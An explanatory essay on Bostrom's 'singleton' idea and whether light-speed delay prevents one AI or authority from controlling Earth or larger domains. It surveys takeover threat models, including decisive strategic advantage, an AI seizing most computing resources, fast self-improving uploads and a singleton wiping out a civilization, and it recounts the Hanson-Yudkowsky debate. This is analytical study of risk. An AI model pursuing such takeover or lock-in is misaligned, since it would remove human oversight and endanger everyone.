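# Singletons: whether one AI or one authority could control everything, and what the speed of light rules out

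## What a singleton is and what the physical objection claims

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency might be an artificial intelligence, a government or a self-enforcing moral code, so long as nothing inside or outside its territory can overthrow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in the early 2000s. It is now used mostly in discussions of advanced AI, where it describes one extreme outcome, in which one system, or the people in charge of it, controls everything. The other extreme is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers coexist with nobody above them.

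Some critics think physics makes a very large singleton impossible. Signals travel no faster than light, a computer can only work on information that has already reached it, and parts of a system that make their own decisions tend to diverge. Whether the critics are right matters because people mainly hope or fear that a singleton would last. If distance eventually breaks up every large power, neither tyranny nor peace can be permanent.

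### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) takes the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. As Bostrom defines it, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from within or without, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include everyone who could interfere, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach.

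Very different things fit this description. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, and an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures arrive at basically the same values, and the "agency" consists of those values and the people who hold them. In the other, a moral code that requires its followers to favour each other spreads until it is universal. Once enough people follow it, and can check on each other well enough, the holdouts do better by joining. If the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated action across the world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. All of these examples can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain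 from shared restraint but whoever went first would lose out.

A singleton can consist of many minds. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, which contains a huge variety of people who have their own goals and may choose what the state does. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". An AI singleton may also have many parts. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They imagine collectives of nearly identical sub-agents (parts of a larger agent that perceive and make decisions locally) that share what they learn even over long distances.

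Critics often mean something narrower by the term. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) opposes the whole idea of a singleton, but it argues against a single, highly coherent artificial agent that imposes its goals on the world. It also treats inner unity as a condition for any stable singleton. An argument against that kind of agent may or may not apply to a federation or a moral code.

A singleton need not do very much. According to Bostrom, a superintelligent machine could enforce a few background conditions, such as a guarantee of security, while remaining barely detectable and otherwise leaving its inhabitants alone. It might even encourage diversity inside its borders where that served its ends. He warns against picturing a giant, rigid, meddling bureaucracy, since only some singletons would be like that. A singleton need not be benevolent either. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and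 colleagues note in *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, that a singleton may wipe out a civilization on coming to power. The more a singleton tries to do, the more information it needs from its territory. Setting every wage requires constant news from everywhere, far more than forbidding a certain class of weapon.

Bostrom also allows many singletons in the universe at once, provided they are too far apart to affect each other, which physicists call being out of causal contact. His definition requires a singleton to be supreme only over everything within its reach, rather than over everything that exists.

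### Why Bostrom expects one

The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's conjecture that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not.

Part of his case is historical. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and lately to multinational organizations and regional alliances. If this trend continued, it would end in a single unit. The evidence is thin because it consists of one trend on one planet, and the last step has never happened. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, a paper on why advanced civilizations might stay compact, draws the opposite lesson from the same record. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers in all of history, compared with countless city-states, and considers the present dominance of large states untypical. He admits that history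 is the weakest of his arguments, but adds that the historical argument for the contrary view is no stronger.

The coordination problems give a better reason. Independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race, which is costly even if no war follows. They may race to claim space, and in a model by the economist Robin Hanson, such a race uses up the resources they are competing for. Competition may push evolution towards forms of life that nobody would have chosen. One state or clique may also get a decisive technology and use it against the rest. It might then become a singleton itself, but Bostrom thinks that one set up beforehand could share the gains more fairly. He expects support for a singleton to grow as such problems become more obvious, perhaps abruptly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, though both were very limited forms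 of world government, and a need for coordination doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide it.

A singleton could also arise without broad support, through a technological lead. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the short entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Such an advantage depends on what everyone else has, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. In the earlier note, Bostrom imagines an agency that makes a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and then uses its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help the agency. Widespread cryptography might hinder it, at least if the agency relied on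 strong central control.

Many people doubt that any project could get so far ahead. They usually object that progress will spread among many projects that trade with and steal from each other, so there will always be rivals that are only slightly weaker. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* quotes this objection and argues against it. The dispute is about economics and politics on Earth, and the speed of light has little bearing on it.

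### Bad singletons and lock-in

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could turn out very badly. "If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad," he writes. When a single state goes bad today, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions also spread into it, and reformers can point to their example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. A good singleton might guard against the danger by keeping a range of different societies within its borders, but nobody could make a bad one do so. Bostrom also mentions lesser drawbacks: extra layers of bureaucracy, and the risks of trying to create a singleton by force while others can still resist.

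The damage might also be permanent. Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew. Whether its goals would also stay the same, perhaps with the help of digital error correction, is a separate question. A singleton might not cause lock-in, since a democratic one might change its policies every few years, and human extinction would lock in a future without a singleton. But a singleton that could neither fall nor reform would fix more of the future than any government has, and this possibility is why the physical objection matters in practice.

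### Light delay

Bostrom's hypothesis extends beyond the Earth. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to a chapter of his 2014 book, reports his notion of a "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about threats to its survival, internally coordinated and without opponents. He asks what abilities it would need to take over much of the accessible universe, and answers that human intelligence would already be enough. This description assumes internal coordination, and anyone who doubts that something spread over light-years can stay coordinated will want an argument for that assumption.

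The physical objection starts from light delay, the least time a signal needs to cross a distance, which is the distance divided by the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second). Genewein and colleagues list this speed among the physical limits that bind any superintelligence. Entangled particles can't be used to send messages faster, because measuring one of a pair leaves the statistics of the other unchanged. The limit already affects ordinary computing. According to ACM Queue, processing power, bandwidth and memory keep growing, while latency, the wait for an answer, shrinks little.

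| Path | Distance | Light delay, one way | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a computer chip | 2 cm | 0.07 billionths of a second | 0.13 billionths of a second |
| To the far side of the Earth, along the surface | 20,000 km | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| From Earth to Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| To the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
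| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |

These times are minimums, and signals in real wires and optical fibres are slower. The last column matters most for government because a central authority must receive news before it can send an order in response. On a human timescale, delays across the Earth are short. But the nearest star beyond the Sun is about two billion times farther away than the far side of the planet, and a question sent there would take more than eight years to answer.

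### Four claims inside one objection

People who say that physics rules out a singleton may mean any of four things:

1. One mind cannot be both large and fast.
2. A centre cannot command distant parts in time.
3. Parts that decide locally will diverge or rebel.
4. Some parts can never be reached at all.

A person can hold any one of these and reject the rest, and the people who supply the arguments differ. Several of them were working on the limits of computers, the search for aliens or the expansion of the universe, and weren't thinking about Bostrom's singleton.

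The idea that size and speed conflict in a single mind comes from computing. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed the physical limits on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers as big as planets or bigger. He observed that the faster such a system runs, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside, so it must either be small or avoid the need for long-range communication. The subjective delay is the light delay multiplied by how many times faster than a human the mind thinks. For a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, the 0.13 seconds light takes to reach the far side of the Earth and return would feel like a day and a half. Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, concluded that a large aggregate of computers could not "be of one mind", since much of it would always have outdated information about the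 rest. He expected fast minds to crowd together in settlements a few hundred metres across. Ćirković makes a similar argument about whole civilizations, which he expects to stay compact because delay, limited bandwidth and noise make them less efficient beyond some size, though none of these arguments excludes a mind that is large and slow.

Distance makes central command difficult even if nobody tries to build a giant mind. Henson asks how much communication delay a society can tolerate before it splits into smaller ones. He recalls that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, but is unsure what that implies for much more advanced societies. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres compares a cosmic government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery. Gliese 581, a relatively close star, is 20.4 light-years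 away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about eighty years to reach it, and news of its safe arrival would take another twenty to return. Torres concludes that no government could keep order from the top down across such distances, and fears that colonies without a common authority would end up at war.

If a central authority can't steer its distant parts, it has to let them decide for themselves, and they may stop wanting what it wants. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, a search for the waste heat of alien civilizations, Wright and colleagues (2014) argue that a shared culture depends on coordination and collective action, which both fail once messages take a good part of a lifetime, or much longer than cultures take to change. They expect a species that has settled many stars to be many separate civilizations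 with a common origin, and they doubt that one conqueror could rule farther out than light travels in a lifetime. An AI would face a similar problem if it were subject to value drift, the gradual change of an agent's or institution's goals.

Palladium's argument for rebellion doesn't depend on distance. Any large agent has to create specialized parts, these parts develop conflicting interests, and once the agent has beaten every outside enemy, nothing forces them to cooperate. On this view, a singleton would break up even on a single planet, where light delays are a fraction of a second. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a preprint on aligning AI with human interests, briefly makes a similar argument that rigid control from the top has nearly always created pressure to challenge or share it. Both arguments often appear alongside the one about the speed of light, but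 neither depends on it.

Some parts can never be reached because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, carrying distant galaxies away from each other until no signal sent from one can ever arrive at the other. The distance at which this happens is called a causal horizon. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculated that if a civilization spreads from galaxy to galaxy at more than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, no message from most of the volume it finally occupies will ever reach home. Olson writes that, for the people who sent the ships, settling that region is much like settling the inside of a black hole.

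## A single mind the size of a planet or larger

The claim that one mind cannot be both large and fast rests on the finite speed of light, c. If a signal must pass between two parts of a system within a time t, the parts can be at most ct apart, because that is how far light travels in that time. If one part must send a signal and receive a reply within t, the limit is ct/2, because the distance is covered twice.

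| Time allowed | Greatest distance, one way | Greatest distance if a reply must come back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| 1 microsecond (a millionth) | 300 m | 150 m |
| 1 millisecond (a thousandth) | 300 km | 150 km |
| A tenth of a second | 30,000 km | 15,000 km |
| 1 second | 300,000 km | 150,000 km |

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so every 1,000 km of fibre adds 5 milliseconds of delay. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) applies this to AI training, in which many processors have to stay synchronized. If a training system tolerates only 1 millisecond of delay, its sites must lie within roughly 100 km of each other, and extra bandwidth cannot increase that distance.

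The same rule applies to brains, whose signals are far slower. Sandberg measures how closely knit a system is by dividing its length by the distance a signal covers in one processing cycle. The higher this delay ratio, the more cycles pass before a signal from one part reaches another. A human brain is about 10 cm across, its nerve signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its neurons have a cycle of about a millisecond, so the ratio is close to 1. The mind as a whole takes a few tenths of a second to act. Sandberg estimates that if its signals moved at the speed of light, a mind of human speed could stretch to 30,000 km, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delay began to slow it down.

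The figure is similar for consciousness. Several theories, including integrated information theory and global workspace theory, tie unified experience to loops of signals that close within a short window. Sendall (2025) argues in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* that this unity fails once a signal's round trip between essential parts takes longer than the window, even if nothing in the system has broken. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, Sendall puts the maximum size at 10,000 to 100,000 km, to the nearest power of ten. Since the signal must travel both ways, the more exact limit is 15,000 to 75,000 km. The argument doesn't apply to theories that don't require such loops, and a slower mind might have a longer window.

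At human speed, then, a mind as big as the Earth is within the limit.

### Faster thought makes the world larger

An AI might think much faster than a human, and the faster it thinks, the longer signals seem to take. For a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, a year of thinking takes 32 seconds, and light appears to travel 300 metres per subjective second, about as fast as an airliner. Light takes 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so the mind would wait a subjective month for a reply to a question sent there.

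For a mind that thinks a billion times as fast as a human, light covers 30 cm per subjective second, which is slower than walking pace. An answer from the far side of the Earth takes more than four subjective years to arrive. Humans would wait about twice that long for an answer from the nearest star. Faster thought in effect makes the world larger, because more happens locally while a message travels.

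The gap between processing speed and communication speed will probably widen. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that optical fibres already carry signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, so communication is close to its limit. Switches could become roughly 100,000 times faster before the energies they use began to break molecular bonds. A large system will therefore contain parts that cannot interact within one processing cycle.

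Fast minds would not necessarily break the world up into isolated communities that nothing could govern as a whole, as slow transport once did, because not every part of a mind has to run at top speed all the time. An AI that needs an answer from another continent can wait for it, or think about that matter slowly while it thinks about local matters quickly. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a civilization that works this way. The outside universe seems frozen to its individual members but moves at a convenient pace for the civilization as a whole.

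### Even a laptop has to work in parallel

Only some computations can be split among many processors. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers, where many processors can each add a pair, then add the results in pairs, and finish in far fewer steps than one processor would need. Predicting the orbits of three bodies that attract each other can't be split up this way, because each step depends on the one before. A system with long internal delays can be very good at the first kind of problem but gain nothing on the second.

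Lloyd's 1999 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculated how fast an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could run, and how much information it could store. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time of πħ/2E for a bit to change state, where E is the energy available to the switch and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the laptop could use its entire mass as energy, it would perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. The maximum number of operations per second doesn't depend on the design, because dividing the same energy among a thousand times as many switches would make each one run a thousand times slower.

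The design does affect communication delays between the parts. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, long enough for each bit to flip several billion times. The machine therefore has to work in parallel, with most operations using only nearby data. Squeezing it into a smaller space shortens the delay, but the delay falls to about the time of one flip only when the kilogram has collapsed into a black hole with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres. The black hole would perform as many operations per second as the laptop, but with a much smaller memory of about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Physicists can't yet say whether anyone could program it, even in principle, because they don't have a theory of quantum gravity.

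Nobody will build the ultimate laptop either, because its memory would be in a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. His more modest version stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter and flips it 10¹⁵ times a second. Each bit could still flip about 300,000 times in the time light takes to cross the one-litre computer.

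This is a problem for using delay to test whether something is one mind. If parts that wait thousands of cycles for each other belong to different minds, then a fast enough laptop would count as many minds. Most people would still call it one computer if its parts worked on one program. A high delay ratio shows that the parts must do a lot on their own, but not whether they share a purpose.

### Sandberg's giant computers

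Sandberg ends his 1999 review with sketches of three enormous machines. He chose them to show how differently a designer could trade off size, speed, heat and memory.

| Machine | Form | Internal delay | Temperature | Memory, as Sandberg gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Solid sphere of diamond-like material, 9,000 km in radius | 0.03 seconds from centre to surface | 4 K (−269 °C) | up to 10⁴⁷ bits |
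| Uranos | Swarm of separate machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 11 minutes on average | 395 K (122 °C) | up to 10⁵² bits |
| Chronos | Ball of quark matter, 100 km in radius | 0.0003 seconds from centre to surface | up to a billion K | up to 5 × 10⁶¹ bits |

Zeus has nearly twice the mass of the Earth and is laid out like a brain. The processors form a layer about 1,350 metres thick near the surface, and connections fill the interior. Each processor has about a hundred links. Only one link in a hundred is long, but the long links take up more than 99.9 per cent of the volume. The switches work in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, so the delay ratio for the sphere is around 40 billion. Zeus stays cold by computing almost entirely with reversible operations, which don't erase information and so need not release heat.

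Uranos takes in far more energy than Zeus because it surrounds a star, and it can erase about thirty trillion times as many bits per second. The tradeoff is a delay ratio more than ten thousand times higher. Sandberg suggests that the two might be combined, with spheres like Zeus orbiting outside the Uranos swarm as archives.

Some of these figures are wrong. The matter in Uranos would contain only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so 10⁵² bits is too many. At ten atoms per bit, an estimate Sandberg quotes elsewhere in the paper, Uranos could hold about 10⁴⁹ bits. The error in Chronos is more serious. It would have a mass of 5 × 10³⁵ kg, and by Sandberg's formula that much matter forms a black hole if it fits inside a radius of about 740,000 km. Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent this, but nothing only 100 km in radius could spin fast enough. Zeus and Uranos are still useful examples of scale, and their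 delays depend only on their dimensions.

Heat limits such machines as much as delay does. The heat a solid sphere produces grows with its volume, while the heat it can radiate grows only with its surface. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates the maximum size of a sphere that sheds heat only from its surface and melts at 3,600 K. Its radius could be at most 2 km if it produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain, or 470 metres if it used very efficient electronics running at full speed.

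In the same post's model, slowing the computer to 3 per cent of its original speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, so the sphere can be 470 km in radius and do far more computing in total. The sphere's radius grows a thousandfold, but the radius of the region that can stay synchronized grows only about thirtyfold, so the larger machine contains roughly 30,000 times as many separately synchronized regions. The post concludes that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build than Jupiter-sized ones, and that anything as big as a planet would compute reversibly or consist mostly of storage.

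Sandberg nevertheless conjectures that a mind could be much larger than a human's and keep its high-level unity if it had more levels of fast and slow systems. In humans, he argues, fast low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour by themselves, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. This lets people react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow. People don't notice the arrangement. Experiments suggest that they feel they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier, and patients still experience themselves as a single mind after surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the larger mind Sandberg describes, the highest levels would be very slow, but events would still seem to them to happen in real time.

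This is a conjecture from one example, since evolution has produced no brain with a delay ratio in the billions. But it does show that the physics of delay allows at least one kind of large mind. Sandberg, who did as much as anyone to work out the limits, thought so too.

### Rivals and response time

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues against singletons on the grounds that a slow mind is safe only if nothing faster threatens it. The paper lists six constraints that would decide whether one AI could come to dominate all others. The last is locality, meaning that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond as a whole, and therefore how much of its computing power it can use in time during a contest.

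Suppose a rival can make a move in one millisecond. To respond within the next millisecond, an agent must send news of the move to a computer and get an order back. Light can make that round trip in time only if the computer is within 150 km, so even an agent that owned the whole planet could respond using only the computers it already had nearby.

An agent could station copies everywhere in advance and let them act on predictions of what will happen. Takahashi accepts that this reduces the delay, but cites two results from computer science that limit it. Brewer's CAP theorem concerns data copied between several sites. If the connection between the sites fails, each must either give answers that may be out of date or give none. The FLP result, named after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, shows that if even one process may fail, no procedure can guarantee that the rest will reach agreement in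 finite time. Takahashi grants that a system that can wait long enough can often avoid both problems in practice. But he argues that adding copies cannot increase an agent's advantage forever, because distant copies are not guaranteed to agree quickly.

The theorems prove less about distance than they may seem to. The FLP result applies to networks in which a message can take any length of time to arrive. Light delay is long but predictable, so a machine that receives no message by the expected time can conclude that something has gone wrong. Copies also don't have to agree before every move. Two garrisons of one army can each repel a raid without consulting the other, as long as neither disrupts the other's plans.

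Locality also limits the rival to the computers near the scene, so size gives little advantage in very fast contests but a large one in slow contests, such as research, industry and the accumulation of weapons. Takahashi concludes that an AI trying to become a singleton by seizing most of the world's computing resources would have to meet many stringent conditions. That seems right for an AI surrounded by equals, but once no equals are left, it needs only enough force in each place to deal with whatever might arise there.

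### Swarms around stars and black holes

In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss what very large artificial minds would look like through a telescope. They considered "Dyson Minds", swarms of computers that draw their energy from a star or, preferably, from the hot gas around a giant black hole. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the discussion came down to a trade-off between power and delay.

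A compact design, such as a single ring of machines in a low orbit, can pass messages between its parts quickly but catches only a little of the available energy. An extended design catches much more, but its messages take much longer. Signals would take about ten minutes around a star like the Sun, and anywhere from days to years around a giant black hole. The participants thought that delay might matter more than total power in determining whether such a system was one intelligence or a loose federation of smaller ones.

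They also proposed ways to handle the delay. They argued that the parts of a Dyson Mind will probably never all be in sync, so its designers should make sure that they don't have to be. Each machine would do as much as possible with information from nearby, and the whole would synchronize only when a result required it. This would produce several "rates of cognition": fast controllers beside the energy collectors, a few coordinators for each ring, and a slow global layer. Over time, the slow layers could shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones.

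Messages could be divided in the same way. Urgent news is usually short and could go by laser or radio. Bulk data could travel in physical storage on orbiting couriers, which are slow but can carry a great deal. In the report's example, a swarm about three light-years in radius surrounds a black hole of ten million solar masses. A signal takes 3.3 years to get from the centre to the edge, and an orbit at the edge takes 30,000 years, but a courier would still deliver a large enough shipment of data sooner than laser or radio could transmit it.

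Curtis and colleagues leave open whether the swarm would be a single mind. A coherent mind might have no maximum size, provided its architecture could adapt to ever longer delays. Building one would also take extraordinary continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years. Otherwise the swarm might become an ecosystem of sub-minds, some cooperating and some competing, with little in common except a way of exchanging messages. Some of the proposed techniques would make that outcome more likely. For instance, systems of independent experts that rarely exchange results tolerate delay very well, but Curtis and colleagues call them less than ideal for creating a single coherent mind.

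All this is informed speculation. The participants discussed building a simulator to test such designs. Until somebody does, the claim that coherent minds have no maximum size is about as well supported as the claim that they must break up.

### Does a growing mind have to split?

Many people draw the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence must divide into semi-autonomous agents as it grows. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues in passing that a galaxy-sized system would become a set of loosely coupled components instead of a unified mind, because delays of tens of thousands of years would rule out coordination in real time.

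The premise is correct, but the conclusion follows only if a mind must coordinate all its parts in real time to be unified. Animals are a counterexample to that assumption. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex through the spinal cord pulls the hand away before the brain registers any pain. The brain may then spend a week deciding whether to replace the stove. The reflex is semi-autonomous and much faster than deliberation, but nobody thinks the spinal cord is a second agent. It serves the same body, and the brain can work around the reflex, for instance by deciding that the person should wear gloves.

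Organizations are a closer comparison. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. A company whose offices communicate by overnight post has an internal delay of about a day, roughly a hundred thousand to a million times longer than a human thought. An Earth-spanning AI running at a million times human speed would wait a subjective day and a half between question and answer, so it would be about as integrated as the company. Companies with such delays can still sign contracts, pursue strategies and drive each other out of business.

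How much a slow global layer can do depends on how often it can receive signals from all its parts and send signals back. The table gives the fastest possible rate for systems of different sizes.

| System | Distance across | Round trip | Complete exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-sized computer | 12,700 km | 0.085 seconds | 12 per second |
| Swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 300 million km | 33 minutes | 43 per day |
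| Swarm one parsec in radius around a giant black hole | 6.5 light-years | 13 years | 8 per century |
| System spanning the Milky Way | 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 5 per million years |

A swarm around the Sun could consult all its members more than forty times a day. That is too slow to fight a fast battle as one mind, but the swarm could still decide what to build, which experiments to run and what its local parts may do without approval. Physics therefore allows a single agent with quick local parts and a slow centre, though not a mind of that size that reacts as a whole within a second.

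The comparison with reflexes is weakest where the parts are intelligent. A spinal reflex is too simple to have plans, but a local part of a planet-sized AI might be cleverer than any human and could develop different goals. Delay forces the centre to give such a part a lot of freedom, but it doesn't change the part's goals. If all the parts have the same goals, they can act on their own for a long time without becoming rivals.

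But the centre can do less as distances grow. Around a giant black hole, the global layer could still settle a few large questions in a century. Across the Milky Way, it could complete only five exchanges in a million years, and the situation that prompted an order would be up to 200,000 years old by the time the order arrived. Such a system might count as one agent if all its parts pursued the same goals, but they would have to rely almost entirely on the knowledge and goals they set out with.

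## One AI or one group in control of the Earth

The argument that signal delay prevents central control is weakest on a single planet, because a central authority could receive news of almost any physical event on Earth and send an order in reply before much had changed. Light reaches the far side of the Earth in 67 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds, or 200 for the round trip. An intercontinental missile moving at about 7 km per second travels only 1.4 km in that time, and its whole flight lasts about half an hour. Armies, factories and crowds are slower still.

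Even to a mind a million times faster than a human, a delay of 67 milliseconds would feel like only 18.5 hours. Human governments have ruled despite much longer delays. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although it could take two years to send a question to Madrid and get an answer. In the late 1700s, a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta. An AI would have to think roughly 160 million times faster than a human before the Earth felt that large to it.

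The delay reduced those empires' control. Richard Wellesley, governor-general in India from 1798 to 1805, fought expensive wars of conquest that alarmed the East India Company's directors in London. They could do little except recall him, and by then he had taken the territory. Despite this weak control over its governor-general, the Company kept India.

Modern databases show that a system can act as one despite delays between its parts. Google's Spanner keeps copies of the same data on several continents and gives every user one agreed version. A change becomes final only after a majority of the copies have accepted it, so a change shared between continents takes at least one round trip. The machines also track how far their clocks might disagree, usually by a few milliseconds, and wait that long before confirming a change so that all changes have the same order everywhere. If a cable breaks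 and separates the copies, those on the smaller side stop accepting changes. A world authority could keep its laws, budgets and orders consistent in the same way. With a round trip of 0.2 seconds, it could make five decisions a second even if each depended on the last.

The speed of light wouldn't stop the authority from ruling the planet, but a distant centre would respond too late to win very fast contests. The authority would therefore need local guards with permission to act alone.

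Whether one AI or group could gain control of the Earth depends on economics and strategy. Thinking speed also matters, but it mostly helps the leader, because a fast mind gains far more from a head start than it loses to communication delays.

| Thinking speed compared with a human | Fibre signal to the far side of the Earth feels like | A one-day lead feels like |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | under 2 minutes | 2.7 years |
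| 10,000 times | 17 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 28 hours | 2,700 years |

### Could one project pull far ahead?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving each other, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, and he had a skilled team working on it for years.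 But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied in "Total Nano Domination" that Engelbart had depended on everyone else. He had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and he couldn't improve either. A technology that makes its own inputs would avoid this dependence. Yudkowsky's example was molecular nanotechnology, whose machines could build more of themselves. Suppose a hundred groups are racing to make such machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. By one calculation, some self-copying machines could spread through the whole Earth in two days.

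Yudkowsky then raised several objections to his own example. A group with self-copying machines still has to design weapons or some other means of governing, and a week may not be enough. Self-copying also would not arrive all at once. One country's machines might make 90 per cent of their own parts while a rival's made 50 per cent, and both countries would still have nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive this gradually, mainly because design and debugging would stay difficult after manufacturing became easy.

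Uploads that could do research would remove that last bottleneck. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology already exists, and one team gets working uploads a day before anyone else. They run at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year to work on their own software. That work brings them to 100,000 times human speed, and the next hour gives them more than a decade. By then they may be running a million times faster than a human and working on their own intelligence. The scenario depends on fast computers being available before uploads are. If the first uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owners no special advantage. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, because he thought somebody would build a dangerous AI sooner. He wanted to show that races become less stable as a technology takes over more of its own supply chain and research.

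Hanson thought futurists tend to imagine too much self-sufficiency. Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to supply than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wants to found them, because people who cut themselves off from world trade become poor. Isolated groups grow more capable over time, but connected groups stay far ahead of them. Hanson also argued that the gap between winners and losers is larger when a few design choices are crucial or a resource is easy to grab and defend. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on each other's products make it smaller. He thought farming and industry spread their gains more widely than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

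Yudkowsky agreed with the list but expected AI to fall on its unequal side. He thought AI projects had less in common with each other than nanotechnology projects did, so they would find it harder to trade improvements, and a few insights could matter a great deal. Events since then have favoured Hanson on this point, as competing laboratories have used similar methods, hired each other's staff and copied each other's results within months. But the race has not yet reached the stage that worried Yudkowsky most, in which AI does the research with little human help.

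### Does expecting a winner provoke a war?

Two days after Yudkowsky's post, Hanson answered with "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that anyone can describe a new technology as a decisive battle, and that describing it this way tends to make it one. If one side believes that its rival will accept nothing short of total victory, it stops cooperating, suppresses dissent and puts everything into winning. The rival then has good reason to do the same. Hanson accepted that uploads could make one group enormously rich if the last breakthrough came when computers were already cheap. But he thought others would need to fear conquest by that group only if it saw itself as fighting a war. Companies that expected peace would seek profits and come to depend on each other. He added that governments have wasted a great deal of money on technological races they thought they had to win.

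Yudkowsky responded by separating three possible situations:

1. Progress is smooth, and nobody can take everything even if nobody shares.
2. Progress is steep enough that a leader who shares nothing will pull away, though sharing would prevent it.
3. Progress contains cliffs, where one discovery gives its owner the option of taking over the world whatever anyone shared before.

Expectations can bring about the result they predict only in the second situation. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology there and AI in the third.

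In *Singletons Rule OK*, his next post, he argued that "winner-take-all" describes a technology and implies nothing about what the winner will do. Some minds would take control and kill everyone, while others might take control and leave people alone. He abhorred the idea of a future without any singleton, in which many powers could attack each other at will. They would spend vast resources on defence, race to consume the universe before their rivals did, and have no way of stopping a sadist with a private star system from torturing a trillion trillion captive minds. He thought any good future needed some rules that held everywhere. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he would want uploads to set up a constitution controlled by majority vote.

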